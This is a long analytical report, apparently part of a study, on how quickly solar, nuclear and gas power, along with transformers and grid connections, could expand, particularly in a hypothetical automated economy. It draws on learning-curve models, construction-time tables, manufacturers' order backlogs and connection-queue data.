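If installers put up all 1,100 GW of panels that factories could make in 2027, total solar capacity would grow by about 31%, roughly the rate of 2025. Using the spare factory capacity would therefore restore recent growth for a year or so, but could not raise it much. Doubling total solar capacity in 2027 would take 3,500 GW of panels, about three times what the factories can produce, and keeping up that pace would then require doubling factory capacity every year. The growth of module manufacturing capacity between 2021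 and 2023 shows that it can double in two years with human labour, at least when the industry is a small part of a large economy.

Installation might also go faster than yearly totals suggest. China connected 93 GW in May 2025, equivalent to 1,100 GW a year. However, much of the construction had taken place in earlier months, so the figure reflects a deadline's effect on connection dates more than how fast crews can build.

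### The learning rate

Panels have become cheaper as the industry has made more of them. Economists describe this with an experience curve, also known as Wright's law:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*X*/*X*₀)^(−*w*)

Here *X* is the total number of panels the industry has ever made, *C* is the cost of a panel, and *C*₀ and *X*₀ are their starting values. The exponent *w* measures how steeply the cost falls as *X* grows. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), and the learning rate is the resulting percentage fall in cost. Our World in Data puts the learning rate for solar panels at around 20%, which makes *w* about 0.32.

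Lower costs bring in more buyers, whose orders lower the cost again. This feedback can sustain exponential growth by itself only if buyers respond strongly enough. Suppose that a 1% price cut raises yearly sales by *ε*%, that a 1% rise in cumulative production cuts prices by *w*%, and that sales and cumulative production both grow at a rate *g*. Prices then fall at a rate *wg*, which makes sales grow at *εwg*. For sales growth to be at least *g*, *ε* must be at least 1/*w*, or about 3.

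The recent record suggests a weaker response. Panel prices roughly halved in 2023 and solar additions rose by 85%, which implies an *ε* of about 0.9. This estimate is rough because buyers care about the cost of a whole solar farm, which fell by less. But if it is close, cheaper panels can't have caused most of solar's growth without help from subsidies, rising electricity use or expensive fuel. In an automated economy, electricity demand would rise quickly regardless of panel prices, which would strongly support solar's growth.

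Further cuts in panel prices will also matter less. In the United States, where tariffs keep panels at about $0.385 per watt, Joule Post puts the cost of a large solar farm at $0.80 to $1.60 per watt. Panels cost about a third as much in Europe. At that price, most of a developer's spending goes on land, steel, cables, labour and the grid connection.

The most influential forecast based on experience curves is *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, which Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues published in *Joule* in 2022. They collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year.

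Way and colleagues replaced such projections with an experience curve that includes random shocks. In their model, the change in a technology's cost each year depends on the growth of cumulative production plus a random shock, part of which carries over into the next year. They estimated the typical size of the shocks from tests on the histories of more than 50 technologies. The model gives a range of likely costs for any path of production. In their "fast transition" scenario, solar, wind and batteries keep growing at about their then-current rates for another decade and then slow, replacing nearly all fossil fuels by around 2050. They estimated that this would cost the world trillions of dollars less than keeping the fossil-fuel system.

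Prices have since fallen faster than an ordinary experience curve would predict. Solar panels became 90% cheaper between 2015 and 2024, according to Fulghum and colleagues. Total capacity doubled just over three times in those years, so a 20% learning rate would have cut prices by only about half. A 90% cut would have taken ten doublings at that rate. Battery pack prices fell 56% in two years, while cumulative cell production probably doubled about once. Some of this must be real progress in manufacturing. But many makers have been selling at a loss, and prices below cost can't last, so the true learning rate is lower than these figures imply.

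The forecast is less useful for judging the speed of deployment, because Way and colleagues assumed a growth path rather than predicting one. Solar generation has grown by 27% a year since 2020, similar to the path in their fast transition scenario. If annual additions stay flat from 2026 on, generation will soon fall behind that path.

### What slows deployment

Solar farms in the same region all generate at the same time, so each new one lowers the price that the others receive. In May 2025, solar supplied 11% of the world's electricity but about a quarter of what people used at midday, according to estimates by Fulghum and colleagues. Hungary gets 27% of its electricity from solar over the year, but solar supplied 91% at 1 p.m. on an average day in June 2025. At that hour, a new solar farm there would have very little other generation to replace. Unless its owner can store the power or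 find a new use for it, the price will drop towards zero and sometimes below.

Grid operators then order some solar farms to switch off, which is called curtailment. In Chile, where solar supplies a quarter of the electricity, new solar capacity fell by 37% in 2025 as curtailment and congested power lines made projects less attractive. Solar's share was much lower in India, but the country still curtailed a good deal of midday solar power in the second half of 2025 because its coal plants had to stay on to meet evening demand and can't reduce output below a technical minimum. Projects in many countries also face long waits for a grid connection.

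Low midday power prices are less of an obstacle to solar growth in an economy that can shift its electricity use to the daytime. Automated factories could run by day and stop at night, for example. But leaving expensive machines idle most of the time would reduce their output and slow the growth of the whole economy, so storing power is usually better.

Batteries can already make solar power available at night. The solar capacity added in 2025 raised average output by about 1,700 GWh a day, and the batteries added that year could shift 14% of it to other hours, up from 5% in 2022. Chile added enough batteries to shift 76% of its new solar output, and Australia 53%. Chile's curtailment of wind and solar power rose by 8% in 2025, but would have risen by 43% without the country's batteries.

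Shifting half of the world's new solar output to later hours would have required about 850 GWh of new batteries in 2025, more than three times what the world installed. Existing battery factories had enough spare capacity to make them, so a battery shortage did not limit solar growth that year, although one could appear quickly if solar grew several times faster.

Storing summer power for winter costs far more than storing power for a day. A battery that charges every day for 15 years delivers its full capacity about 5,500 times, so a pack that costs $70 per kilowatt-hour of capacity adds a little over one cent to each kilowatt-hour it delivers. A battery that stores summer power for winter delivers its capacity only 15 times in the same period, which adds almost $5 to each kilowatt-hour. These figures cover only the pack and leave out interest and energy losses, but no plausible fall in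 battery prices would make up for a cost several hundred times higher.

Countries far from the equator will need another source of power in winter, such as wind or gas, or many more panels than they need in summer. German solar farms generate at most a fifth as much in December as in June. An automated economy would be freer to put its factories and data centres in sunny regions near the equator, where the seasons matter little.

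Most of these obstacles limit what solar power is worth to buyers, not how fast anyone can build it. They help explain why additions fell in 2026 while factories stood idle. An economy short of energy would pay for batteries and power lines that are not worth building today, but it would still have to make them.

### How many doublings would take solar to world scale

Solar generated 2,778 TWh in 2025 and the world used 31,779 TWh of electricity, by Ember's count. Matching that total would take 11.4 times as much solar generation, or 3.5 doublings. Matching primary energy supply, which is 600 EJ or about 167,000 TWh, would take 60 times as much, or 5.9 doublings.

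From 2020 to 2025, solar generation grew at a continuous rate of 23.6% a year and doubled every 2.9 years. At half that rate, it would double every 5.9 years. The table shows the first year solar generation would exceed each target. In two rows, the target keeps growing as it did in 2025.

| Target | At the recent rate | At half the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity, fixed at the 2025 level | 2036 | 2046 |
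| World electricity, growing by 3% a year | 2037 | 2053 |
| Primary energy, fixed at the 2025 level | 2043 | 2060 |
| Primary energy, growing by 1.7% a year | 2044 | 2066 |

The primary energy rows probably overstate how much solar power needs to grow, since much of the energy in fossil fuels is wasted. If electricity could do the same work with half the energy, solar would need one fewer doubling, which would shorten the time by about three years at the recent growth rate.

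These dates are not forecasts. For solar output to reach current world electricity use in 2036, builders would have to add around 7,000 GW of panels a year by then, more than ten times the 2025 record and six times what today's factories can make. An ordinary economy, whose electricity use grows by 3% a year, would have little reason to build so many factories, so solar growth would probably flatten into an S-curve well before then.

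If additions instead stay at 600 GW a year, as the IEA's forecast implies, total capacity would keep rising for decades, but by a smaller percentage each year. If panels last 35 years, capacity would level off at about 21,000 GW, when old panels wear out as fast as new ones are installed. That many panels would generate only about 70% of the electricity the world uses now.

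## Nuclear power: what sets the pace of construction

Nuclear plants run day and night in every season, so they avoid most of the problems that make extra solar power less valuable. But they take far longer to build. A large solar farm can be finished in 6 to 18 months, whereas even the fastest national nuclear programmes have taken four to five years from pouring a reactor's first concrete to connecting it to the grid, usually after years of preparation. Nuclear generation reached a record 2,702 TWh in 2025, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. That was only 35 TWh more than in 2024, while solar generation rose by 600 TWh.

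### From site to full power

A nuclear developer first chooses a site, carries out environmental studies and applies for a licence. Crews then dig the foundations and pour the first concrete of the reactor building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, measures construction time from that pour until the reactor first supplies the grid. Other sources measure until commercial operation, which begins weeks or months later.

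During construction, crews put up the containment building, install the reactor vessel and steam generators, and connect miles of pipes and cables. They then run hot tests, which bring the reactor to its working temperature and pressure without fuel. After these tests, they load the fuel, start the first sustained chain reaction (first criticality), connect the plant to the grid and raise its power in steps.

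The table shows how long these stages took at Chinese plants that use the Hualong One, a standard design of about 1.1 GW. The dates come from three World Nuclear News articles: *Chinese reactor enters commercial operation* (Zhangzhou), *Construction under way of second Zhaoyuan unit* (Zhaoyuan) and *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones* (Taipingling).

| Stage | Plant | Duration |
|---|---|---|
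| Founding of owner company to construction licence | Zhangzhou | 8 years |
| Government approval to first concrete | Zhaoyuan 1, Taipingling 3 | 15–18 months |
| First concrete to end of hot tests | Taipingling 2 | nearly 5 years |
| End of hot tests to operating licence | Taipingling 2 | 9 months |
| Operating licence to first criticality | Taipingling 2 | 8 weeks |
| First criticality to grid | Taipingling 2 | 9 days |
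| Grid to commercial operation | Taipingling 2 | 30 days |

Taipingling 2 began commercial operation only three months after it received its operating licence, but it had waited nine months for the licence. Taipingling 1 took 17 months to get from the end of hot tests to first criticality. Repairs, paperwork or a lack of urgency probably explain more of these gaps than the tests do.

Preparation takes years in the West too. The owners of Vogtle 3 and 4 in the US state of Georgia applied for a site permit in 2006 and poured the first reactor concrete in 2013. Britain granted planning consent for Hinkley Point C in 2013, and builders poured the first reactor concrete in late 2018.

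Slow planning delays the start of a nuclear programme but need not slow it afterwards, because a country can prepare dozens of sites at once. Long construction times are harder to work around, because each reactor ties up steel, machinery and crews while it is being built. A reactor fleet that doubled every year with five-year builds would always have 31 times its operating capacity under construction.

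### National programmes

The next table gives construction times from first concrete to grid connection. The averages up to 2000 come from the IAEA's *Average Construction Time Span*, and the Chinese average comes from IAEA figures in The Korea Times (2016). The time for Zhangzhou 2 comes from the World Nuclear Association, and the time for Shin Hanul 2 comes from Statista's *median construction time for reactors since 1981*. The other recent entries use official start and connection dates.

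| Reactors | Connected to grid | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1977–1982 | 23 | 64 months |
| France | 1983–1988 | 26 | 77 months |
| France | 1995–2000 | 4 | 126 months |
| Japan | 1983–1988 | 13 | 47 months |
| South Korea | 1995–2000 | 6 | 57 months |
| United States | 1971–1976 | 47 | 71 months |
| United States | 1983–1988 | 33 | 138 months |
| China | 20 years to 2016 | 28 | 68 months |
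| Zhangzhou 2, China | 2025 | 1 | 62 months |
| Shin Hanul 2, South Korea | 2023 | 1 | 126 months |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2023–2024 | 2 | about 122 months |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2022 | 1 | about 200 months |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2024 | 1 | about 204 months |

Between 1977 and 1988, France connected 49 reactors to the grid, which took an average of 71 months to build. A longer average of 126 months covers only four reactors, the first of a new design, though The Korea Times reported it as the French average and *Perspective on Nuclear Construction* (Davis, 2016) repeated it as the historical figure.

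Construction times can lengthen even as a country gains practice, as they did in France and the United States while both were building reactors continuously. French reactors became larger, and the state utility slowed its programme once it had ordered more capacity than the country needed. In the US, regulators changed safety rules during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. High interest rates and weak demand also led American utilities to delay projects. South Korea, which repeated similar designs, kept average construction times between 57 and 64 months from the late 1970s to 2000, but Shin Hanul 2 later took twice as long.

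Among all reactors completed by March 2023, the median time from first concrete to commercial operation was 6.3 years, according to data scientist Hannah Ritchie's *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?* (Sustainability by Numbers). For reactors started since 1990, the median was 5.7 years, which is somewhat too low because it leaves out reactors that were still under construction, such as Flamanville 3. Ritchie finds it fairly convincing that countries build quickly when they have to, as France did when demand was rising and delays meant blackouts. An automated economy short of power would have the same incentive to build quickly.

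### Parts, fuel and people

A country can build many reactors at once only if it has enough parts, fuel and workers. The reactor pressure vessel, which holds the core, is one of the hardest parts to make. Manufacturers forge its largest steel rings from single ingots that can weigh more than 500 tonnes, and only about half a dozen companies have presses big enough. A vessel typically takes around three years from order to delivery. In the late 2000s, Japan Steel Works could make the largest forgings for only about five reactors a year, and buyers paid deposits years ahead to reserve a place.

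China has since built its own heavy presses. It has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022, according to Yicai Global's *China Begins Building First Hualong One Reactor With Cooling Tower*, so its forges can presumably make about ten reactor vessels a year. Adding 400 GW of Hualong Ones in one year, enough to double the world's nuclear capacity, would take about 360. But forgings limit only certain designs. Canada's heavy-water reactors hold their fuel in hundreds of narrow pressure tubes instead of one large forged vessel, and small reactors can use forgings that more companies can make.

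Fuel production would have to expand too. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in ordinary reactors. Enrichment plants raise this share to 3–5% for most large reactors, and other factories turn the enriched uranium into fuel rods. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, so a country that won't buy from Russia has fewer suppliers.

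Expanding a nuclear fleet also takes a lot of uranium. A gigawatt of capacity needs about 150 tonnes of natural uranium a year, but its first core takes 300 to 450 tonnes. A fleet that doubled in a year would therefore need three to four times as much uranium that year as a fleet of constant size. The World Nuclear Association's *Executive Summary* (2026) says that mining, conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication all need early investment because they have long lead times.

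Large sites also employ thousands of people. More than 9,000 worked at Vogtle at its peak, many of them welders, electricians and inspectors with nuclear qualifications. Such skills fade when building stops. Builders of Flamanville 3 had to redo faulty welds on its main steam pipes, and an official French review in 2019 attributed the plant's delays to lost skills, unrealistic planning and weak project management. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was complete. Some of the delay on each project therefore came from building a new design for the first time.

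AI systems could make construction speed depend less on practice. Once one robot welder had learned a procedure, all the others could use it, and a pause in building would not erase the knowledge. Suppliers would still need time to rebuild any factories they had closed.

### What is under construction

The IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026) lists 77 reactors under construction as of July 2026, with a combined capacity of 80.7 GW. China has 37 of them, India eight, Russia five and the United States none. Yicai Global quotes an official Chinese count of 53 for China, which probably includes approved reactors whose first concrete has not been poured.

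China had about 62 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 2025, another 43 GW under construction and a target of 110 GW by 2030, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. To meet the target, capacity would have to grow 12% a year, a rate that doubles it every six years. But the reactors under construction at the end of 2025 would bring the total to only 105 GW, and few reactors started since then are likely to be finished by 2030.

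Worldwide plans imply slower growth. The World Nuclear Association puts government targets and identified projects at a total of 1,457 GW in 2050, which would mean capacity doubling about every 13 years. Even tripling capacity by then would require about six times as many construction starts a year as now. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026), from the independent World Nuclear Industry Status Report, reports four grid connections that year, although plant owners had expected 13.

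The United States is restarting three closed plants (Larson, 2026, *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*), which together would add a little over 2 GW. Palisades in Michigan, which closed in 2022, is the furthest along, though about a year late. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes (Michigan Public, 2026, *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly*), and a fuel assembly later tipped over in the reactor. Workers had finished loading fuel by the end of November 2026 (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). A restart avoids most of the construction work, but a country soon runs out of closed plants worth reopening.

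American small-reactor projects have permits but no construction dates:

- **Clinch River, Tennessee.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a 300 MW reactor, the BWRX-300, after a 14-month review, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The state-owned developer is still negotiating over who will share the cost. A first reactor of this design is under construction at Darlington in Canada.
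- **Long Mott, Texas.** The chemical company Dow has a permit for four 80 MW reactors, which the NRC granted after 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Dow has not decided whether to build them. If it does, it expects them to start early in the 2030s.

Supporters expect small reactors to be faster to build because factories can make a larger share of each one. Ritchie agrees that they could be, but found no clear link between size and construction time among existing reactors. At the Changjiang site in Hainan province, work on a 125 MW small reactor and a large Hualong One both began in 2021. The large reactor reached the grid in August 2026, while the small one was still being tested. The small one is the first of its design, so later copies may well be faster to build.

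### Which low-carbon source has grown fastest

*China-U.S. cooperation to advance nuclear power* (Cao et al., *Science*, 2016) compared how much low-carbon electricity countries had added per person in their best decade. Nuclear programmes such as Sweden's and France's had added far more than wind and solar in countries such as Germany. *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power* (Lovins et al., 2018) replied that this ranking depends on the choice of metric and period.

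A comparison with recent solar growth shows that the reply is right about the metric. The nuclear figures in the table are based on rounded official statistics.

| Yearly increase | France, nuclear, 1980–1990 | World, nuclear, 1985 | World, solar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity added | 25 TWh | 220 TWh | 600 TWh |
| Per person | 450 kWh | 45 kWh | 73 kWh |
| Share of all electricity | about 7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

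France added far more electricity per person, though solar added far more in total. The per-person measure favours France because it compares one rich country with a world average that includes many countries that can afford little new capacity of any kind. The two worldwide figures are more comparable, and on those solar added more electricity while nuclear added a slightly larger share.

The comparison also depends on the period chosen. By 2016, the French and Swedish nuclear booms were long over, while solar power was still growing quickly, so comparing each source's best decade up to then meant comparing nuclear power's peak with an early stage of solar's growth.

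The share of all electricity is the most useful measure of growth in total supply. By that measure, France's nuclear growth of 7% a year was roughly ten times the peak that Cherp and colleagues measured for wind or solar in a typical country. The French programme is good evidence that a determined government can expand nuclear power quickly, even when reactors take more than five years to build. It doesn't show that nuclear would be the faster choice now, when solar factories have spare capacity and few countries build reactors regularly.

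### What automation could change

Robots could work on a reactor around the clock, and AI systems could finish the detailed design before crews pour the first concrete. Robots could scan each weld as soon as it cooled, so that crews could find faults before covering the weld. Factories could assemble large sections of a plant while crews prepared the site, but this does not guarantee faster construction. Vogtle's design relied on factory-built modules, which arrived late and with defects, so some of the delay moved from the site to the factory.

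Binder suggests that robot crews working round the clock could build ordinary industrial structures in three to six months. Human crews built Tesla's Shanghai car factory in 168 days. But a reactor has far thicker concrete, many more safety-critical welds and a longer test programme. Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 is probably still the fastest-built large modern reactor. It reached the grid in 1996, 39 months after first concrete. Two years seems a plausible guess for a standard design with robot crews, but no one has tried it.

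Some steps depend on physical processes that extra labour would not speed up much:

- **Concrete.** It gains most of its strength within weeks, but thick sections heat up as they harden and can crack if they cool unevenly. Crews therefore pour a containment wall in layers. Precast sections could avoid some of the waiting.
- **Commissioning.** Operators heat and cool the whole plant slowly to avoid damaging thick metal parts, and they check it at each power level. Better instruments could shorten the checks, but a fault that appears only at full power will still appear at the end.
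- **Fuel supply.** New mines and enrichment plants have construction times of their own, and a finished reactor can't start without its first core.

How quickly reactors are licensed depends on what regulators will accept. AI systems could write and check applications in days, but a government could still require years of operating experience with a new design before allowing hundreds of copies.

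Binder estimates that a fully electrified economy running on nuclear power could grow at 50% a year, compared with 79% for one that uses fossil fuels and 45% for one that uses solar power and batteries. These figures calculate the cost of construction delays at today's interest rates. Delays would cost much more in an economy growing that fast, so the true nuclear figure would be lower, and nuclear would probably lose its small advantage over solar.

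### Breeder reactors and fuel doubling time

Ordinary reactors extract less than 1% of the energy in mined uranium, because almost all of that uranium is uranium-238, which these reactors mostly leave unused. A breeder reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium faster than it uses up its fuel. It can get more than 60 times as much energy from each tonne of uranium, which would matter greatly for a fleet many times larger than today's.

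The surplus plutonium can start new breeders, but it builds up slowly. Let *M* be the fissile material (the part of the fuel that sustains the chain reaction) that one reactor needs, including fuel that is cooling or going through reprocessing. Let *C* be the amount it destroys each year, and *B* the breeding ratio, the amount it makes for each tonne it destroys. The reactor then produces enough surplus to start a second one after

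*T* = *M* / ((*B* − 1) × *C*) years.

Owners of a large fleet can pool their surplus and use it immediately. The fleet then grows at a continuous rate of 1/*T*, so it doubles in 0.693 × *T*. The table uses round numbers for a 1 GW breeder.

| | Moderate design | Optimistic design |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding ratio, *B* | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Fissile material needed, *M* | 5 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| Destroyed each year, *C* | 0.8 tonnes | 0.8 tonnes |
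| Surplus each year | 0.16 tonnes | 0.32 tonnes |
| Time to fuel a second reactor, *T* | 31 years | 12.5 years |
| Fleet doubling time | 22 years | 8.7 years |

The moderate case is close to what the French prototype Phénix achieved, a breeding ratio of about 1.16. Faster reprocessing would help by reducing *M*, the plutonium tied up both inside and outside the reactors. But even if *M* fell to 3 tonnes and the breeding ratio rose to 1.5, the fleet would need about five years to double. Breeders that relied on their own surplus plutonium could not support an economy that doubled every year.

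Owners could instead start new breeders with enriched uranium, or with plutonium from the used fuel of ordinary reactors. The five tonnes of uranium-235 needed per gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium. Mines produce about 60,000 tonnes a year, enough to start some 60 GW of breeders, or about 15% of today's nuclear capacity. A breeder fleet that doubled every year would therefore need uranium mining and enrichment to keep doubling too, and each reactor would use fuel more efficiently only after it had started.

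## Gas turbines, transformers and grid connections

A gas-fired power station takes one to three years to build, far less than a nuclear plant, and it can run at any hour. But a large turbine ordered at the end of 2026 from GE Vernova, the maker with the longest order book, would probably arrive in 2031 or later. Solar developers can buy panels immediately, but in the United States they often wait years to connect to the grid. Most of these delays come from queues, which may limit growth much less than slow construction does.

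### From order to power

A gas plant needs a site, a pipeline connection, an air-pollution permit and a turbine. Gas plants and large solar farms also need transformers, which raise the voltage so that power can travel long distances. They need switchgear too, the breakers and switches that cut off a faulty line. Before a plant can connect, the grid operator studies whether existing lines can carry its output and may ask the developer to pay for upgrades. A large user, such as a data centre, goes through a similar study and needs its own substation.

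Many of these steps can run in parallel, so the slowest one usually determines when the project is finished. The table gives rounded industry estimates. The turbine waits are for 2026 and the others are for 2023 to 2025.

| Step | Time for the work itself | Usual total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | about 1 year | 3–5 years |
| Large transformer | 5–16 months | about 2.5 years |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | under a year | 2–3 years |
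| Construction of a gas plant | 1–3 years | 1–3 years |
| Construction of a large solar farm | 6–18 months | 6–18 months |
| US grid connection | months for studies, years if it needs new lines | about 5 years from request to operation |

### The turbine makers' order books

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines.

| Maker | Turbines on order | Yearly output | Expansion plan |
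|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, including reservations | 20 GW | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders | 15–16 GW | capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 32–35 GW | – | twice the 2024 level |

GE Vernova (2026) reported in its October results that orders and reservations had grown by 6 GW in three months. A reservation holds a place on the production line before the customer signs a firm order. The output plan is from July, when GE Vernova expected to reach a rate of 20 GW a year that summer. The figures for the other two makers, including both totals for Mitsubishi, come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026).

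At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need six years to fill its existing contracts. With its planned expansion, it would finish in about 2031. This is consistent with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reported in July that the company was taking reservations for that year. Siemens Energy estimates its wait at about three years.

GE Vernova's plan would increase output by about 11% a year, fast enough to double it in seven years. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110–120 GW of gas turbines a year, up from its earlier forecast of 90–100 GW, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). If those turbines ran at 60% of capacity, each year's additions would generate around 600 TWh a year, as much as the increase in solar generation in 2025. Some of that would replace coal power instead of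 adding to supply.

### Why the makers expand slowly

GE Vernova's average turbine price per kilowatt in 2026 will be nearly 50% above the 2025 level, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Such prices would normally lead manufacturers to build as many factories as they could, but two earlier booms have made turbine makers wary of expanding.

Developers in the United States added roughly 200 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2005. Orders then collapsed, and Calpine, one of the largest buyers, went bankrupt. General Electric bought Alstom's power business in 2015, just before demand fell again, and wrote off more than $20 billion in 2018. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, while customers wanted about 110. General Electric and Siemens each cut thousands of jobs.

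Four hundred turbines a year, at 250–300 MW each, come to 100–120 GW. The industry therefore had enough capacity in 2017 to meet roughly the demand that Siemens Energy now expects. Much of the present shortage comes from capacity that manufacturers have since closed or let go.

The manufacturers could afford to expand faster. Siemens Energy has an order backlog worth €164 billion, nearly four times its yearly revenue, but is aiming for revenue growth of only 12–14% a year until 2030, according to cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf*. It also plans to buy back up to €9 billion of its own shares by then, on top of an existing €6 billion programme. GE Vernova's board has doubled its buyback limit to $20 billion. An economy that reinvested all its output would put that money into factories.

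Their caution is reasonable for companies that answer to shareholders. The Japanese investor SoftBank has ordered just under 8 GW of equipment from GE Vernova for a combined power plant and data-centre site in Ohio. In November 2026 SoftBank took a charge of $3.7 billion after revising its purchasing plans for data-centre projects, including this one, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the contract's value and expects no change in the near term. But this order equals 40% of the company's yearly output, and a few cancellations of that size could leave a new production line idle.

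Turbine blades are a physical obstacle to making more gas turbines. The blades nearest the flame work in gas hotter than their alloy's melting point, so they need internal cooling channels, and in the most efficient turbines each one is a single metal crystal. Only a few foundries can cast them in large numbers, chiefly those of the American companies Howmet and Precision Castparts, and these foundries also supply jet engine makers. A new foundry takes perhaps two or three years to open, including the time customers need to test its blades.

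### Transformers and switchgear

Transformers provide the clearest evidence of how much of a wait is queueing. In 2010, American buyers received large transformers 5 to 16 months after ordering, according to the US Department of Energy. By mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. The manufacturing process had hardly changed. Workers still wind copper around a steel core, dry the insulation in an oven, fill the tank with oil and test the result. At least half of the 2025 wait was therefore probably spent queueing.

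Transformer makers are now adding capacity faster than turbine makers. Siemens Energy is investing about €2 billion to double its transformer output by its 2028 financial year, according to Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Investor presentation summary*. Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova took over in February 2026, planned its highest factory spending for 2026 to support sales in 2028, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. This suggests that new investment takes about two years to increase output.

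GE Vernova is also spending $9 billion to buy Trench, which makes components for high-voltage equipment in 11 plants, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026). The purchase secures parts for GE Vernova but doesn't add to world capacity. The price is nearly four times what Siemens Energy expects to spend on doubling its own transformer output.

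New transformer factories need more grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills roll and heat to align its crystals so that it loses less energy as the magnetic field reverses. The United States has only one producer. JFE Steel of Japan and JSW Steel of India agreed in 2023 to build a plant in India and planned full production for the 2027 financial year, so an ordinary, well-funded project takes about four years.

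### Connection queues

According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 2,300 GW of power plants and batteries were waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024, well above the capacity of all the plants already running. Most of these projects will probably never be built. Developers completed only 13% of the capacity for which they requested connections between 2000 and 2019 and had it operating by the end of 2024. Projects finished in 2023 typically took five years from connection request to full operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

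The two problems make each other worse. Applying used to be cheap, so developers applied for several sites and kept the one with the lowest connection cost. When a project drops out, the grid operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it in the queue, because those studies assumed it would share the cost of a new line or transformer. Federal rules from 2023 require operators to study projects in groups and demand larger deposits, which should remove some speculative requests.

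Better software could finish grid connection studies in days, but the grid would still need more physical capacity. According to S&P Global (2025), utilities in some US regions need to double their grid capacity within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. New long-distance lines are the slowest part of that expansion, mainly because of permits. Developers proposed the SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona in 2006 and started construction in 2023. China built the Changji-Guquan line, which is almost four times as long, in about three years.

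### Going around the grid

Many data-centre developers now generate power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. They use small gas turbines, piston engines or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. These machines arrive by truck, and developers can add them a few at a time. Batteries smooth the sudden swings in a data centre's demand and can keep it running through short interruptions. Manufacturing capacity for the smaller generators is also limited. Bloom Energy, the leading maker of fuel cells for data centres, announced in 2025 that it would double its output to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, which is only a tenth of GE Vernova's turbine output.

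The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty appliance factory into a data centre in 2024. The company said construction for its first 100,000 AI chips took 122 days. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power, so xAI brought in gas generators and turbines on trailers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, approved a 150 MW supply in November 2024, and the substation for it opened in May 2025. On-site power let the data centre start about ten months before the main grid supply arrived. That head start matters a lot to a company racing its competitors, but it is much shorter than a five-year queue.

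The Memphis site needed only a few hundred megawatts, but a developer who wants gigawatts still has to wait in the queue for large turbines. For example, SoftBank's Ohio site will get most of its equipment in 2028 and 2029, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*.

### Permits and local opposition

In the United States, the builder of a large gas plant needs an air permit before starting construction, and the permitting agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. xAI ran its first turbines without a permit, arguing that temporary machines were exempt. Residents and civil-rights groups objected to the pollution. In July 2025, about a year after the data centre started up, the county granted a permit for 15 turbines.

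Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, regards disputes over data centres as normal for infrastructure. But he has questioned whether some installations are a sensible way to generate power if they cause noise and pollution, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Energietechnik*. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American data centres that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

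Texas has been one of the easiest states in which to connect a large user. By November 2025, large users had asked its grid operator for more than 200 GW, over twice the grid's record demand. A state law passed that year makes new large users cut their consumption in emergencies, and in August 2026 Texas ordered a pause on data-centre connections. Such a pause can delay a data centre even when its turbines, transformers and lines are ready, and faster construction would not help.

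### Whether a queue limits growth

Binder's growth calculations include the time needed to make a machine or put up a building, but leave out order backlogs. He argues that a long backlog for turbines or transformers shows only how many customers are in line. He is right when growth is steady. If turbine output doubles every year and every buyer orders five years ahead, the wait stays at five years, but supply still doubles every year. Build time is different because a turbine that took five years to make would tie up steel and machinery, which an unstarted order does not.

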